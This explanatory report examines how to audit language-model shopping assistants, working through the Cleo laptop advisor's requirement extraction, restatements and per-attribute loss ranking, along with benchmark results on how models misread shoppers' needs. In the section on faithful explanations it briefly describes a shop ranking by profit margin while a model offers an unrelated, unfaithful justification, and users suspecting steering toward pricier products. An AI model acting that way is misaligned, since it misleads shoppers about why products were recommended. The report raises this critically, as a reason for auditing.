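# Auditable product recommendations from language models: stated user needs and per-attribute scores

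## Background: product advice from a language model and what it means to audit it

A product recommender is software that selects and ranks the few items in a shop that a particular customer is likely to want. Many shoppers now use an assistant built on a language model (LLM), a system trained on text that produces text in response to a written instruction, called the prompt. The customer describes what they want in ordinary words. The assistant may ask a question or two, then recommends a few products and briefly explains why they fit. Auditing this advice means checking how the system arrived at it. The auditor is someone other than the operator or the shopper, such as a regulator or an academic researcher.

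Many people already ask language models for product advice. When OpenAI launched a shopping research feature for ChatGPT in November 2025, it said that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find and compare products. Four months later, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) listed Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot among the retailers that had connected to OpenAI's product discovery system. *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026) reported a National Retail Federation survey in which 49% of consumers planned to use AI for their holiday purchases. Much of the advice these shoppers get is prose, which can sound equally reasonable whether or not it reflects how the system chose the products.

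Two methods could make the advice easier to check. The first is a restatement, a sentence in which the assistant tells the user how it understood the request. The second is to rank the products with a fixed formula instead of the language model. For each product and requirement, the formula computes a loss, which measures how far the product is from meeting the requirement and is zero if the product meets it. *Cleo* (Schott, Lattenkamp and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in a laptop advisor of the same name.

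### From a request to a ranked list

Any recommendation, whether from a salesperson or from software, takes roughly five steps: read the request, find candidates, filter them, rank those that remain, and explain the result. Distinguishing these steps is useful because a system can show how it does some of them but not others.

Suppose a shopper asks for a big MSI laptop for video editing at about £1,000. The system first turns this request into attribute values. The shopper stated the brand and budget, but the system has to interpret the rest. "Big" becomes a 17-inch screen, and "video editing" becomes a dedicated GPU (a separate graphics chip) and perhaps 16 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage. A requirement that the system adds in this way, without the shopper stating it, is an inferred requirement. The system then finds candidate products in a fixed catalogue or through a live web search.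 Filtering removes every candidate that fails a hard constraint, which is a requirement that a product must meet to be considered. In this example, the brand could be a hard constraint.

Ranking requires judgement. In an example from Schott and colleagues, two MSI laptops both have the large screen and the dedicated GPU. One costs £1,291, which is £291 over budget, and has the full terabyte of storage. The other costs £887 and has about half the storage. No fact about the two machines settles which should rank first. Price and storage are soft preferences in this case, meaning that a shopper would trade one against the other, so the order depends on whether going £291 over budget is worse than having half the storage. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two, and current designs differ in who does.

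### Three ways to divide the work

In a conventional web shop, a shopper looking for a laptop ticks boxes in a filter menu, chooses a sort order such as price, and compares the remaining laptops herself. Schott, Papenmeier and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Did I Say Again?* that the ticked boxes also remind her how she narrowed the selection. A chat has no such reminder, so she may wonder how the system interpreted her words. But to use the filter menu, she must already know, for example, that video editing calls for a dedicated GPU, and shoppers are often unsure which attributes matter to them.

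At the other extreme, the language model does everything, from reading the request to writing up the choice. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "LLM-based recommenders" for systems in which the model itself generates the recommendations in answer to a prompt. ChatGPT's shopping feature comes close to this design. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a product appears when ChatGPT perceives it as relevant to the user's intent. The inputs include product data from outside providers, answers the model generated before it considered any new search results, and OpenAI's safety and product policies. Their weight depends on the request. For example, price counts for more when the user gives a budget of $30.

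OpenAI does not say how much weight each factor carries. It warns that the model can misread intent. For example, a user who has said they dislike clowns may never see a clown costume for their dog, though they might have been open to one. The model also writes labels such as "Budget-friendly", which may mean only that reviewers often mention good value. An outsider can learn from this which factors the model considers, but still can't work out why one dog costume made the list and another did not.

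The third design is a hybrid, in which a separate component, the ranker, orders the products and the language model handles the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe a related category, LLM-enhanced recommenders, in which the language model assists a conventional system, for instance by inferring a user's preferences from past behaviour and written feedback. Conventional recommenders mostly learn from records of earlier interactions, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that growing model complexity has made it hard to explain intuitively why a user received a given item. Moving the ranking out of the language model therefore makes it checkable only if the ranker itself can be checked, so it matters that Cleo's ranker is simple.

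### Cleo in outline

Kevin Schott, Jan Lattenkamp, Daniel Hienert and Dagmar Kern built Cleo, a research prototype, at GESIS, the Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences in Cologne. They presented it in Seattle in March 2026 at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for and use information. Their demonstration paper describes the system and proposes user studies but doesn't report any. Cleo's catalogue has specifications for 3,638 laptops, the same number as in the Amazon data behind an earlier, rule-based assistant from Schott, Papenmeier and colleagues. The user types or speaks, and Cleo replies and shows the nine top-ranked laptops. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens the table of losses.

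Each message that states or changes a need sets off four stages.

1. The language model extracts the requirements and updates the requirements record, the structured list of attribute values that the system stores as the user's needs.
2. The ranker re-ranks the catalogue. It drops laptops with the wrong brand or type of GPU, computes losses for price, memory, storage and screen size, and sorts by total loss, lowest first.
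3. The language model writes the reply, including the restatement, from the updated record and the new ranking.
4. The system returns the reply and the top-ranked laptops to the screen.

The ranker is deterministic, so the same record and catalogue always give the same order. It finishes before the model starts writing the reply, so the reply's wording can't change a laptop's rank. The model influences the ranking earlier, in the first stage, when it determines which requirements the formula will use.

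### What a search dialogue should reveal

Schott and colleagues take their idea of openness from *A Theoretical Framework for Conversational Search* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2017), which asks what makes a search system conversational and proposes five properties. Three concern the mechanics of dialogue: either side can take the initiative, the system remembers what came before, and it can reason about sets of items as well as single ones. The other two concern disclosure. User revealment, as *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) summarizes it, means that the system helps users express their need or even discover it. System revealment means that the system lets users see what it can do and what material it holds.

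Cleo's restatement and its table of losses rest on later, wider readings of that second definition. *A Conceptual Framework for Conversational Search and Recommendation* (Azzopardi, Dubiel and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition to include what the system has understood so far, which is what a restatement discloses. The Cleo paper widens it again to cover the system's internal decision-making, which the table of losses is meant to disclose.

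Azzopardi and colleagues also assume that their imagined agent is cooperative, serves the user's interests and does not try to maximise its own benefit. Much of the need for auditing arises because shoppers cannot rely on this assumption. A shop that earns more on some laptops than on others has a reason to favour those laptops in its advice. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) reports a later usability test of Cleo in which two of the seven participants themselves raised the possibility that a commercial advisor would steer them towards more expensive products.

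### Transparent, justified, faithful, auditable

Writers in this literature often use four recurring words interchangeably. Suppose an assistant ranks a 14-inch laptop first.

The system is *transparent* to the extent that it shows how it ranked the products. Beside the laptop, it might display the loss for price, the loss for memory and the total that determined the laptop's rank.

A recommendation is *justified* here if it comes with a reason, such as "this laptop is light enough to carry to work". Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, use "justification" only for a plausible reason that may be unrelated to the algorithm behind the suggestion. The laptop may be light, and that may be a good reason to buy it, even if weight played no part in the ranking.

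An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the decision. If the laptop came first because it was the only one within the budget, then "it is the only one you can afford" is a faithful explanation. The remark about its weight is not faithful, even if it is true.

A recommendation is *auditable* if an outsider can check it. An auditor who has the requirements record, the catalogue and the formula can rerun the ranking and see whether the same laptop ranks first.

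A system can have some of these properties without the others. A shop could rank products by profit margin and have a language model praise the winner's weight, which gives the customer a justification that isn't faithful to how the product was chosen. A model might also give its true reason in a sentence that nobody can verify. A table of losses on the screen gives the shopper a lot of information, but an auditor without the catalogue or the code has only the operator's word that those numbers determined the ranking.

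Schott and colleagues use "auditable" somewhat loosely. They write that every ranking decision in Cleo is auditable because the system exposes the losses, which is a claim about transparency under the definitions above. They make a better argument elsewhere in the paper, where they say that the explanation uses the same loss computations as the ranker. This makes the table faithful by construction, at least as an account of the ranking stage. An outsider would need sufficient access to confirm this, and Schott and colleagues said they would publish the source code.

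### What an explanation is for

An explanation can also succeed at something other than describing a decision accurately. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims: transparency (explaining how the system works), scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong), trust (increasing users' confidence in the system), effectiveness (helping users make better decisions), efficiency (helping them decide faster), persuasiveness (getting them to try or buy), and satisfaction (making the system easier or more pleasant to use). They warn that these aims can be incompatible, so anyone who evaluates an explanation has to say which aim they are judging it against.

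The most obvious conflict is between helping users choose well and getting them to buy. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, links persuasiveness to the interests of sellers and other providers, and notes that a persuasive explanation need not honestly reflect how the model works. Transparency can also conflict with trust. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, users may lose confidence if they cannot follow an explanation or if it exposes system behaviour they dislike.

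Balog and Radlinski tested how the seven aims relate. They asked crowd workers to recommend films to other people and to write a short explanation of each choice that served one of the aims. The recipients then rated each explanation from 1 to 4 on all seven aims. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were correlated. Transparency and scrutability were distinct from that group and from each other.

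For comparison, some recipients saw a plot summary from a search engine, which didn't explain why the film had been picked for them. When recipients judged one film at a time, these summaries scored 3.24 for trust, 0.01 below the highest score, but 2.76 for transparency, the lowest score. Those two averages come from only 29 ratings, and results for films may not hold for laptops. Still, they are a reason not to take trust as evidence that people have seen how a choice was made. Cleo's devices most directly serve the two aims that stood apart from the others. The losses show how the ranking works, and the restatement gives the user something specific to correct.

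Users will not necessarily benefit. In the usability test with seven participants, several liked the ranking explanation in principle, but Schott and colleagues traced the most severe problem they found to it. An auditor who has the catalogue and time to check it may get more out of a table of losses than a shopper with seven minutes. Whether a restatement and a set of losses help the person choosing a laptop or the person checking the advisor is a separate question from what they prove about why a product came first.

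## Stating the user's needs: from a vague request to recorded requirements

Cleo's ranker works with values such as 16 GB or £1,000, but a shopper is more likely to say "something for casual gaming". If the language model translates that phrase into the wrong values, the ranker will correctly sort the catalogue for a need the shopper doesn't have.

### How Cleo fills in the record

To fill in the requirements record, Cleo sends the user's message to the language model with an extraction prompt that pairs example phrases with the values they should produce. In Schott and colleagues' example, "casual gaming" becomes `{"gpu": "dedicated", "ram": 32}`, meaning a dedicated graphics chip and 32 GB of memory. The model has to extend the pattern to phrases the examples don't cover. The prompt also limits the model to laptops and requires it to keep earlier values unless the user explicitly changes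 them.

A task from Schott and colleagues' usability test illustrates that last rule. Participants first asked for a 16-inch Lenovo work laptop at £800, then changed the request to a fast HP device under £600 with more storage. The new request replaces the brand and price but doesn't mention screen size, so under the rule the 16 inches should stay, even if the shopper no longer cares about it. "More storage" doesn't include a number, so the model has to pick one. "Fast" is harder to record because there is no field for the processor. The model can express speed as memory or graphics, or ignore the word, and each choice could produce a different ranking.

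Ordinary code then cleans up the model's output. It converts terabytes to gigabytes, averages price ranges, moves storage values to the catalogue's tiers (256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000 GB) and discards invalid updates, such as a brand missing from the catalogue. These rules are fixed, so an auditor can read and rerun them, but they still involve judgement. A shopper who asks for something between £800 and £1,200 gets a budget of £1,000, so a £1,150 laptop counts as over budget. If a shopper switches from MSI to a brand missing from the catalogue, discarding the update would leave MSI in the recorded requirements.

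The clean-up code checks whether a value is usable, but a usable value may not suit the shopper. For example, 32 GB for casual gaming passes every check. However, *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based version of Cleo that recommends 16–32 GB for "advanced" uses, which include gaming and video editing. The extraction example takes the top of that range for casual players, so a 16 GB laptop that fits the rule-based advice would fall short of the recorded requirement and drop in the ranking.

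### The record and the restatement

Cleo uses a second prompt, the reply prompt, for the restatement. It instructs the model to explain how a vague need became a concrete value, as in "For video editing, I've updated to a dedicated GPU".

The model writes this sentence from the requirements record, but Schott and colleagues describe no step that compares the two. The model could leave out the storage requirement or describe 32 GB as "a bit of extra memory" while the ranker still applied the recorded values. The example sentence also reports only the latest change. A shopper on the fifth message may not remember that a value from the first is still there. (Whether a restatement reveals anything about the model's reasoning is a further question, for the section on what the loss table explains.)

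In the usability test, the ranking confused one participant because it marked a laptop down for storage, which the participant hadn't asked for. Schott and colleagues concluded that Cleo's practice of reflecting needs back "did not go far enough". To fix this, code could print the whole record beside the restatement and flag each inferred requirement, but the record would have to store where each value came from. In the format quoted above, an attribute has only a value, so a one-terabyte requirement that the user typed looks the same as one that the model added.

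Other designs keep more information. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, includes a prompt that tells the agent to track hard constraints, soft preferences and negotiable constraints separately. The agent must also distinguish confirmed requirements from unresolved uncertainties, and remember which products the user rejected and why. But the prompt describes all this as internal state, so a user may not see any of it.

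Cleo instead decides by attribute, always treating brand and GPU type as hard constraints and the rest as soft preferences. A shopper who writes "MSI if possible" therefore sees no other brands, while one who writes "not a penny over £1,000" may still see laptops above that price. The rule matters most for inferred requirements. If the model reads "casual gaming" as a need for a dedicated GPU, Cleo excludes every laptop with integrated graphics, although many casual games run well on them.

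### Separating what the user said from what the model added

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, offer a way to locate this kind of error. They represent a model's answer to a request *q* as

A(q) = (F, B, C, P, I, I_filtered, R),

with a final pick p(q). Their running example is a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000. Either an SUV or a minivan will do, and lower running costs would be welcome. The table applies the framework to this request, with some entries added for illustration.

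| Part | What it contains | Family-car example |
|---|---|---|
| F: facts | What the request states or directly supports | Six seats, at most $20,000, SUV or minivan |
| B_inf: inferences | Added beliefs with evidence in F | The car needs a third row of seats |
| B_assume: assumptions | Added beliefs from general background | The family drives in snow |
| C: hard constraints | Conditions a car must meet | At least six seats, price up to $20,000 |
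| P: soft preferences | Wishes and their priorities | Lower running costs |
| I: candidates | Cars the answer considers | Toyota Sienna, Honda Odyssey, a five-seat SUV |
| I_filtered | Candidates left after applying C | Sienna, Odyssey |
| R: ranking | Order of the remaining cars | Odyssey, then Sienna |

Cleo's record merges the first five rows into one list of values. Hallak and colleagues construct hard cases that show what this merging can hide.

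Suppose the parent mentions that winters are harsh, and the assistant then requires all-wheel drive. According to Hallak and colleagues, the remark is a good reason to ask about weather-related needs, but it doesn't establish that all-wheel drive is a hard requirement. The parent might be happy with winter tyres. An auditor who saw only "drivetrain: all-wheel" in the final record couldn't tell whether the parent had asked for it. Cleo makes much the same mistake when it turns "casual gaming" into a GPU filter.

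In another case, "SUV or minivan" becomes "SUV only". This error is difficult to catch from the recommendation, because a six-seat SUV under $20,000 meets every condition the parent set, but the parent doesn't get to see a minivan that might have been cheaper to run. If the constraints still allow minivans and the listed SUVs suit the request, Hallak and colleagues would not count an SUV-only list as an error in itself. Readers need to see the recorded constraint to tell the two situations apart.

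In the last case, the answer correctly lists six seats among the facts but writes at least five seats among the hard constraints. A restatement based on the list of facts would reassure the parent while the filter let five-seat cars through. Cleo is less prone to this mismatch because its ranker and reply prompt use the same record.

Hallak and colleagues wrote a small program to catch such changes. It compares each number in the constraints with the corresponding number in the request and accepts a difference of up to 10%. Five differs from six by 16.7%, so the program flags the answer. It scores the answer 0.5 because one of the two numbers, the budget, still matches. But the program would accept a ceiling of $21,500 for a parent with $20,000 to spend. Hallak and colleagues call the tolerance a prototype heuristic and say that a real check must use the user's exact requirement.

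### The 19 failure modes

The full framework lists 19 ways in which advice can go wrong, grouped by stage.

| Stage | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts | Omitting a relevant fact; inventing a fact; reversing a preference or attributing it wrongly |
| Attributing beliefs | Drawing an unsupported inference; presenting an assumption as the user's own view; making an assumption that contradicts the request |
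| Forming constraints and preferences | Omitting a constraint; giving it the wrong value; confusing hard with soft; failing to admit that no product can meet all the constraints; excluding a class the user allowed |
| Building the candidate list | Covering too few options; naming a nonexistent or unavailable product; choosing from the wrong tier |
| Filtering | Discarding a suitable product; keeping one that violates a constraint |
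| Ranking | Ignoring stated priorities; picking a product that contradicts the explanation; choosing inconsistently when the same request is repeated |

Eleven of the 19 occur before the assistant considers any product, so a fixed ranking formula does not prevent them. A complete restatement of the request could let the user, who knows what it meant, spot most of the eleven.

Software has more trouble finding them. Hallak and colleagues built prototype checks for all 19; 15 use simple rules and four use a language model as a judge. They then had an AI assistant read 140 answers in full and compared its labels with two of the rule-based checks. The check for omitted facts agreed with the assistant in 96 of 138 definite cases. The check for invented facts agreed in only 44 of 123, partly because it flagged harmless paraphrases as inventions. By the assistant's labels, 88 of the 140 answers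 left a relevant fact out of their list of facts, and 69 of those left it out of the entire answer. The labels come from a single AI reader and cover 20 car requests, so they don't give a general error rate, but they suggest that omissions deserve as much attention as additions.

*ShopSimulator* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 information about a simulated shopper's tastes and examined the failed runs. In 55.82% of them, the model left known preferences partly unused, while in 35.71% it turned limited information into overly specific or strict constraints. In 8.79%, it confused what the shopper wanted now with long-term preferences. *ShoppingComp* (2025), a benchmark curated by 35 experts, also identifies inferring implicit requirements as a dominant failure mode, with errors that spread into later search and reasoning. An assistant that stopped inferring would avoid the overly strict constraints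 but leave more preferences unused, which is a reason to let the model infer requirements and show the user what it inferred.

### Checking 3,129 car answers

Some errors are visible from the recommended product alone. If a shopper insists on a manual gearbox and the model recommends an automatic, anyone can spot the error without knowing how the model interpreted the request.

Hallak and colleagues looked for such conflicts in language models' answers to car requests from a 2019 Reddit forum. For each of 149 requests with an explicit drivetrain or transmission requirement, they checked three answers from each of seven models, or 3,129 answers in total. They compared the main recommendation in each answer with US and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications. An AI assistant reviewed the answers, with no independent human annotators.

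The check confirmed 34 conflicts with a stated requirement. In 356 answers, the evidence supported the recommended configuration. The other 2,739 answers, almost 88%, were undecidable or fell into another category, such as answers that disclosed a trade-off. Mistral-14B, a small open model, produced 17 of the 34 conflicts. The four other open models had three to six each, and the check confirmed none for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8.

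The figure of 34 is a minimum. Many answers don't give enough detail about a car's year, version or market to establish its drivetrain, so any conflicts in those answers weren't counted. Hallak and colleagues confirmed a conflict only if a source proved the violation and the answer neither withdrew the recommendation nor disclosed the trade-off. They also left out budget, seating and any other requirements the user may have had.

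Dividing 34 by the 390 decided answers, which gives 8.7%, doesn't produce a usable error rate either, because those 390 are the answers whose cars the reviewers could identify, and they may differ from the rest. No combination of request and sample had answers from all seven models that the reviewers could decide, so the counts can't be used to rank the models. The zeros for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't show that their advice was free of errors.

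A similar check on headphones was more conclusive because connection type is easier to establish. It covered 44 requests for wired, wireless or Bluetooth models. The evidence supported 795 of 924 answers and left 129 unknown, with no confirmed conflicts.

Every laptop Cleo recommends comes from a catalogue with recorded specifications, so a program could compare each one with the requirements record. That would remove most of the uncertainty about which product a recommendation refers to. Someone would still have to read the user's words to check whether the record matched them.

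### Does writing down the needs improve the choice?

The evidence that a model chooses better after writing out the user's needs is weak. If it did choose better, that would be a reason to ask for a written account even if nobody read it.

Hallak and colleagues tested one version in which Llama-70B, an open model, both interpreted the request and chose the car. Their prompt asked for car advice in labelled steps, the first of which was a list of facts. The researchers filled in this list with sentences from the request for half of the answers and let the model compile it for the rest. They measured how often the model's pick matched a car that Reddit commenters had suggested for the same request.

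Over 400 requests, the match rate was 22.0% with the supplied facts and 22.9% without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8. On the 361 requests short enough for both prompts to contain the same text, the match rate was slightly lower with the supplied facts, at 20.2% against 22.2%. Both prompts asked for structured steps, so this experiment tests the value of a better list of facts and can't show whether structured advice is better than ordinary prose. Matching a commenter is also a poor measure of quality, since the model may recommend a good car that no one on the forum thought of.

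Another comparison changed the procedure. Llama-70B either answered directly or first listed up to 40 candidates and then chose one. With the list, agreement with the commenters fell from 25.3% to 20.3% for cars and stayed at 22.4% for headphones. For laptops it rose from 28.0% to 44.9%, but the counting method favored the list. The researchers' software found a product name in only 75% of the direct laptop answers, a problem that choosing from a numbered list avoided. On the 122 laptop requests where the software could read all the direct answers, the gain was only 1.4 points, with an interval from −9.6 to 12.3. Agreement did not differ clearly in any of the three categories between the model's choice and the first product on its list.

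Summarising the user first has had similarly mixed results. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka, 2025) compared 23 prompts on eight datasets, including films, groceries and clothes. The model received a user's past purchases or other choices and ranked ten items, including the one the user chose next. The main score, nDCG@3, is 1 if the chosen item ranks first, about 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 otherwise.

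One prompt included an instruction to describe the user in 100–500 words before ranking. The table compares this prompt with the basic prompt on five low-cost models.

| Model | Basic prompt | Describe the user first | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.458 | 0.466 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.439 | 0.467 | Better |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.432 | 0.453 | Better |
| Phi-4 | 0.417 | 0.417 | No |
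| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.389 | 0.372 | Worse |

A prompt closer to a restatement told the model to rephrase and expand the task before answering. It raised accuracy by 3.5% on average across the low-cost models but did not help stronger ones. In a smaller test with 160 users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with or without rephrasing, while the cost of the test rose from $3.85 to $9.23. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.526 to 0.515. Summarising the products instead of the user lowered accuracy by 3.8% on average across the low-cost models.

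Kusano and colleagues worked with purchase histories and similar records, which can be long and repetitive. A single chat message about a laptop contains less to condense, so their gains may not carry over. In *User Profiling for Specification-Sensitive Recommendations with Large Language Model Prompting*, Chien, Yen and colleagues (2026) had a model write profiles of users and products from reviews and specifications. They report promising results for predicting users' ratings, which is a different task from interpreting a new request.

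The main justification for a requirements record must therefore be what people can do with it, such as noticing that it lists 32 GB and changing that figure.

### When the user has no requirement yet

A shopper needs an opinion about a value to correct it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shoppers often have none. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which terrain they can safely walk on. Asking them how deep the tread should be won't help, because they haven't formed a preference yet. Saracay and colleagues call forming one preference construction.

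They model it with a set S_t, which contains the features on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. Most tests of shopping agents assume that this set is complete from the start, so that the user can answer any question. In their model it starts small, and what makes it grow depends on the type of feature:

- *Search features*, such as price, only require a question.
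- *Experience features*, such as a style of neckline for some shoppers, require examples. The user recognises what they like on seeing it.
- *Credence features*, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, require an explanation.

A feature's type can depend on the shopper. Memory is a search feature for a gamer who builds computers but probably a credence feature for many other shoppers.

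Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

For a shopper in this position, a restatement can fix a preference too early. Suppose Cleo's restatement includes 32 GB of memory for casual gaming. A shopper who doesn't know what memory does has no grounds to object and may take the number as expert advice. Cleo then keeps the value until the shopper explicitly changes it, so a guess from the first message keeps affecting the ranking.

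Saracay and colleagues did not measure that harm. Their model assumes that a preference, once formed, never changes, so it can't represent a shopper who accepts 32 GB and later regrets it. They did measure how badly agents help users form preferences. In their benchmark, CoShop, an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The pair succeeds if the shopper picks the item they really bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences in advance, but only 27.6% with a shopper whose preferences were still forming. The best result with such shoppers for any of the five models was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes.

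The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered technical explanations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something already stated. Saracay and colleagues point out that such questions retrieve preferences the shopper already has but don't help form new ones. Simply restating the request has the same limitation. The later section on what users gain covers how real users react to restatements and clarifying questions.

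Giving the shopper more information worked better. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones from the catalogue, the simulated shoppers developed 61% of their preferences, up from 44%, and accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

The experiment with the rule-based version of Cleo gives similar evidence from real people. Schott and colleagues showed 251 participants recommendations for laptop attributes in one of four formats: specifications alone, specifications with a label such as "mid-range", specifications with an explanation (for instance, that memory helps a laptop run several tasks at once), or all three together. Novices who received explanations found the advice more helpful and felt they had learned more, while the format made no significant difference to experts. These are participants' own impressions, so they don't show that anyone would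 choose a better laptop.

Cleo could include the same kind of explanation whenever its restatement contains an inferred value. It could also treat the memory requirement as unresolved, as the *RealWorldShop* prompt allows, and show the shopper a 16 GB and a 32 GB laptop side by side before recording either number.

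## Ranking with a loss for each attribute: definition and worked example

Cleo's ranker measures how far each laptop falls short of the memory figure in the requirements record, whichever figure that turns out to be. The rule is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows the judgements it contains, such as how much extra money half a terabyte of storage is worth.

### The ranking rule

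After filtering by brand and GPU type, the ranker sorts the remaining laptops by total loss. It breaks ties in favour of higher customer ratings and lower prices.

Schott and colleagues describe these steps in words but give no formulas. The formulas below are a reconstruction that fits the legend for the numbers in the "Why this ranking?" window, and Cleo's source code may differ. The laptop's price, memory and storage are *p*, *m* and *s*, and the corresponding values in the requirements record are *P*, *M* and *S*.

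| Attribute | Reconstructed loss | Values in the legend |
|---|---|---|
| Price | max(0, (p − P) / P) | 0 within budget, 0.25 at 25% over, ∞ if "way over budget" |
| Memory | max(0, (M − m) / M) | 0 if the laptop meets or exceeds the requirement, ∞ if it is too far below |
| Storage | max(0, (S − s) / S) | Same as memory |
| Screen size | Number of sizes between the laptop's screen and the preferred one | 0 for an exact match, 1 for one size away, ∞ if too different |

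Total loss = price loss + memory loss + storage loss + screen loss

The price formula is the most certain because the legend includes a worked value. For memory and storage, the legend gives only the conditions for a loss of zero and an infinite loss, so their formulas are based on the assumption that a shortfall is scored like an overspend. The paper doesn't list the screen sizes that count as neighbours or give the threshold for "way over budget". An attribute with no value in the record presumably adds nothing to the total.

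### Two MSI laptops

For the video-editing shopper from the opening example, Cleo's record contains a budget of £1,000, 16 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage. Laptop A costs £1,291 and has 32 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage. Laptop B costs £887 and has 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. Both have a 17.3-inch screen and a dedicated GPU, so both pass the filters and have no screen loss.

Each laptop misses one requirement. Counting a terabyte as 1,000 GB, as Cleo's storage tiers do, the reconstructed losses are:

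- Laptop A, price: (1,291 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.291
- Laptop B, storage: (1,000 − 512) / 1,000 = 0.488

| | Laptop A | Laptop B |
|---|---|---|
| Price loss | 0.29 | 0 |
| Memory loss | 0 | 0 |
| Storage loss | 0 | 0.49 |
| Screen loss | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstructed total | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Total printed in the Cleo paper | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Laptop A ranks first on either set of totals. (The language model's written comparison of the same two laptops favours B, a conflict for the next section.) But the printed totals are about twice the reconstructed ones, and Schott and colleagues don't explain the factor. There are several possible causes:

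- *A weight of two.* The ranker may double the losses for price and storage. That gives 0.582 and 0.976, which match the printed figures if the software cuts off the extra digits. With ordinary rounding, 0.976 would appear as 0.98.
- *A different storage formula.* The ranker may count how many times the laptop's storage would have to double to reach the requirement. The result is log₂(1,000 / 512) = 0.966, which rounds to 0.97. Price would still need a factor of two.
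- *Different sessions.* The prices and requirements come from one screenshot and the losses from another, and the paper doesn't say that both show the same conversation. Different requirements alone would not be enough, though. Laptop B has no price loss, so the budget must have been at least £887, which would put laptop A at most 46% over. Laptop A has no storage loss, so the requirement was at most 1 TB, and a laptop with 512 GB would be at most 49% short. The laptops or their prices would have to differ too.
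- *An outdated legend.* The developers may have changed the formulas and left the text as it was.

The factor of two affects how a shopper should read a penalty. In the later usability test, a participant asked Schott and colleagues why a price penalty was "34%". If that penalty came from the task with a £600 budget, it would mean a price of £804 according to the legend, but £702 if the interface doubles the loss.

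The example also doesn't show whether Cleo adds the losses. Each laptop misses only one requirement, so a rule that used just the largest loss would produce the same totals. The rankings would differ for a laptop that was 30% over budget and 25% short of memory. It would rank behind laptop B if its losses were added, for a total of 0.55, but ahead if only the largest loss, 0.30, counted. Schott and colleagues write of a "total loss", which most naturally means a sum.

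### What adding the losses assumes

Adding the losses together trades a shortfall in one attribute against an excess in another at a fixed rate. With a £1,000 budget and a 1 TB requirement, each missing gigabyte counts the same as £1 over budget. Laptop A would stay ahead of laptop B at any price below £1,488. At that price, A would cost £601 more than B for an extra 488 GB of storage, which the shopper could perhaps buy separately as an external drive.

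The rate also changes with the budget, because the price loss is a percentage. The same 488 GB counts as much as going £293 over budget for a shopper with £600 to spend, and as much as going £976 over for a shopper with £2,000. Richer shoppers may well care less about each pound, but Cleo doesn't ask shoppers whether they do.

Weights would make the rate adjustable. In a weighted sum, the ranker multiplies each loss by a number before adding:

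Total loss = w_price × price loss + w_memory × memory loss + w_storage × storage loss + w_screen × screen loss

Laptop B overtakes laptop A when w_storage × 0.488 is less than w_price × 0.291, which means the weight on storage must be less than about 0.6 times the weight on price. The printed losses give almost the same threshold. For a shopper who cares half as much about storage as about price, B's total falls to 0.244, below A's 0.291, so B ranks first. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the winner, so an auditor has reason to ask who chose them.

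Schott and colleagues list "rigid loss weights" as a limitation of Cleo and plan to personalise them. Until then, a shopper who cares less about storage has to change the requirement. If she asks for 512 GB, laptop B meets every requirement and its total loss drops to zero. That works here, but it also removes any preference she might still have for a full terabyte at the right price.

Screen size has the heaviest weight in practice. A laptop one size away from the preferred screen loses a full point, as much as one that is 100% over budget, while a laptop would lose a full point on memory only if it had none. Suppose one laptop has the preferred screen but costs £1,250 and has only 8 GB of memory. Its total loss is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, so it ranks above a laptop that is one size too small but meets every other requirement, which has a total of 1.00. If the ranker doubles the other losses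 and leaves screen size alone, the first laptop's total becomes 1.50 and the order reverses. The unexplained factor could therefore change the recommendations as well as the displayed scores. The legend also doesn't distinguish between screens that are too small and too large, so a bigger laptop could lose a point even if the shopper asked for "at least 15 inches".

For price, memory and storage, doing better than the requirement does not reduce the loss. Laptop A has twice the memory the shopper asked for, and laptop B costs £113 less than she was prepared to pay, but neither difference changes the totals. This rule has some appeal because it stops a shop from using features nobody requested to push expensive machines up the list. It also gives a £999 laptop and a £600 laptop the same price loss.

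The difference between those two laptops matters only in a tie, but ties may be common, particularly early in a conversation. If a shopper has mentioned only a brand, every laptop of that brand has a total of zero, and the tie rule determines their order. Schott and colleagues say this rule combines rating and price but don't explain how, so readers can't work out whether a £700 laptop with 4.1 stars ranks above a £750 laptop with 4.6.

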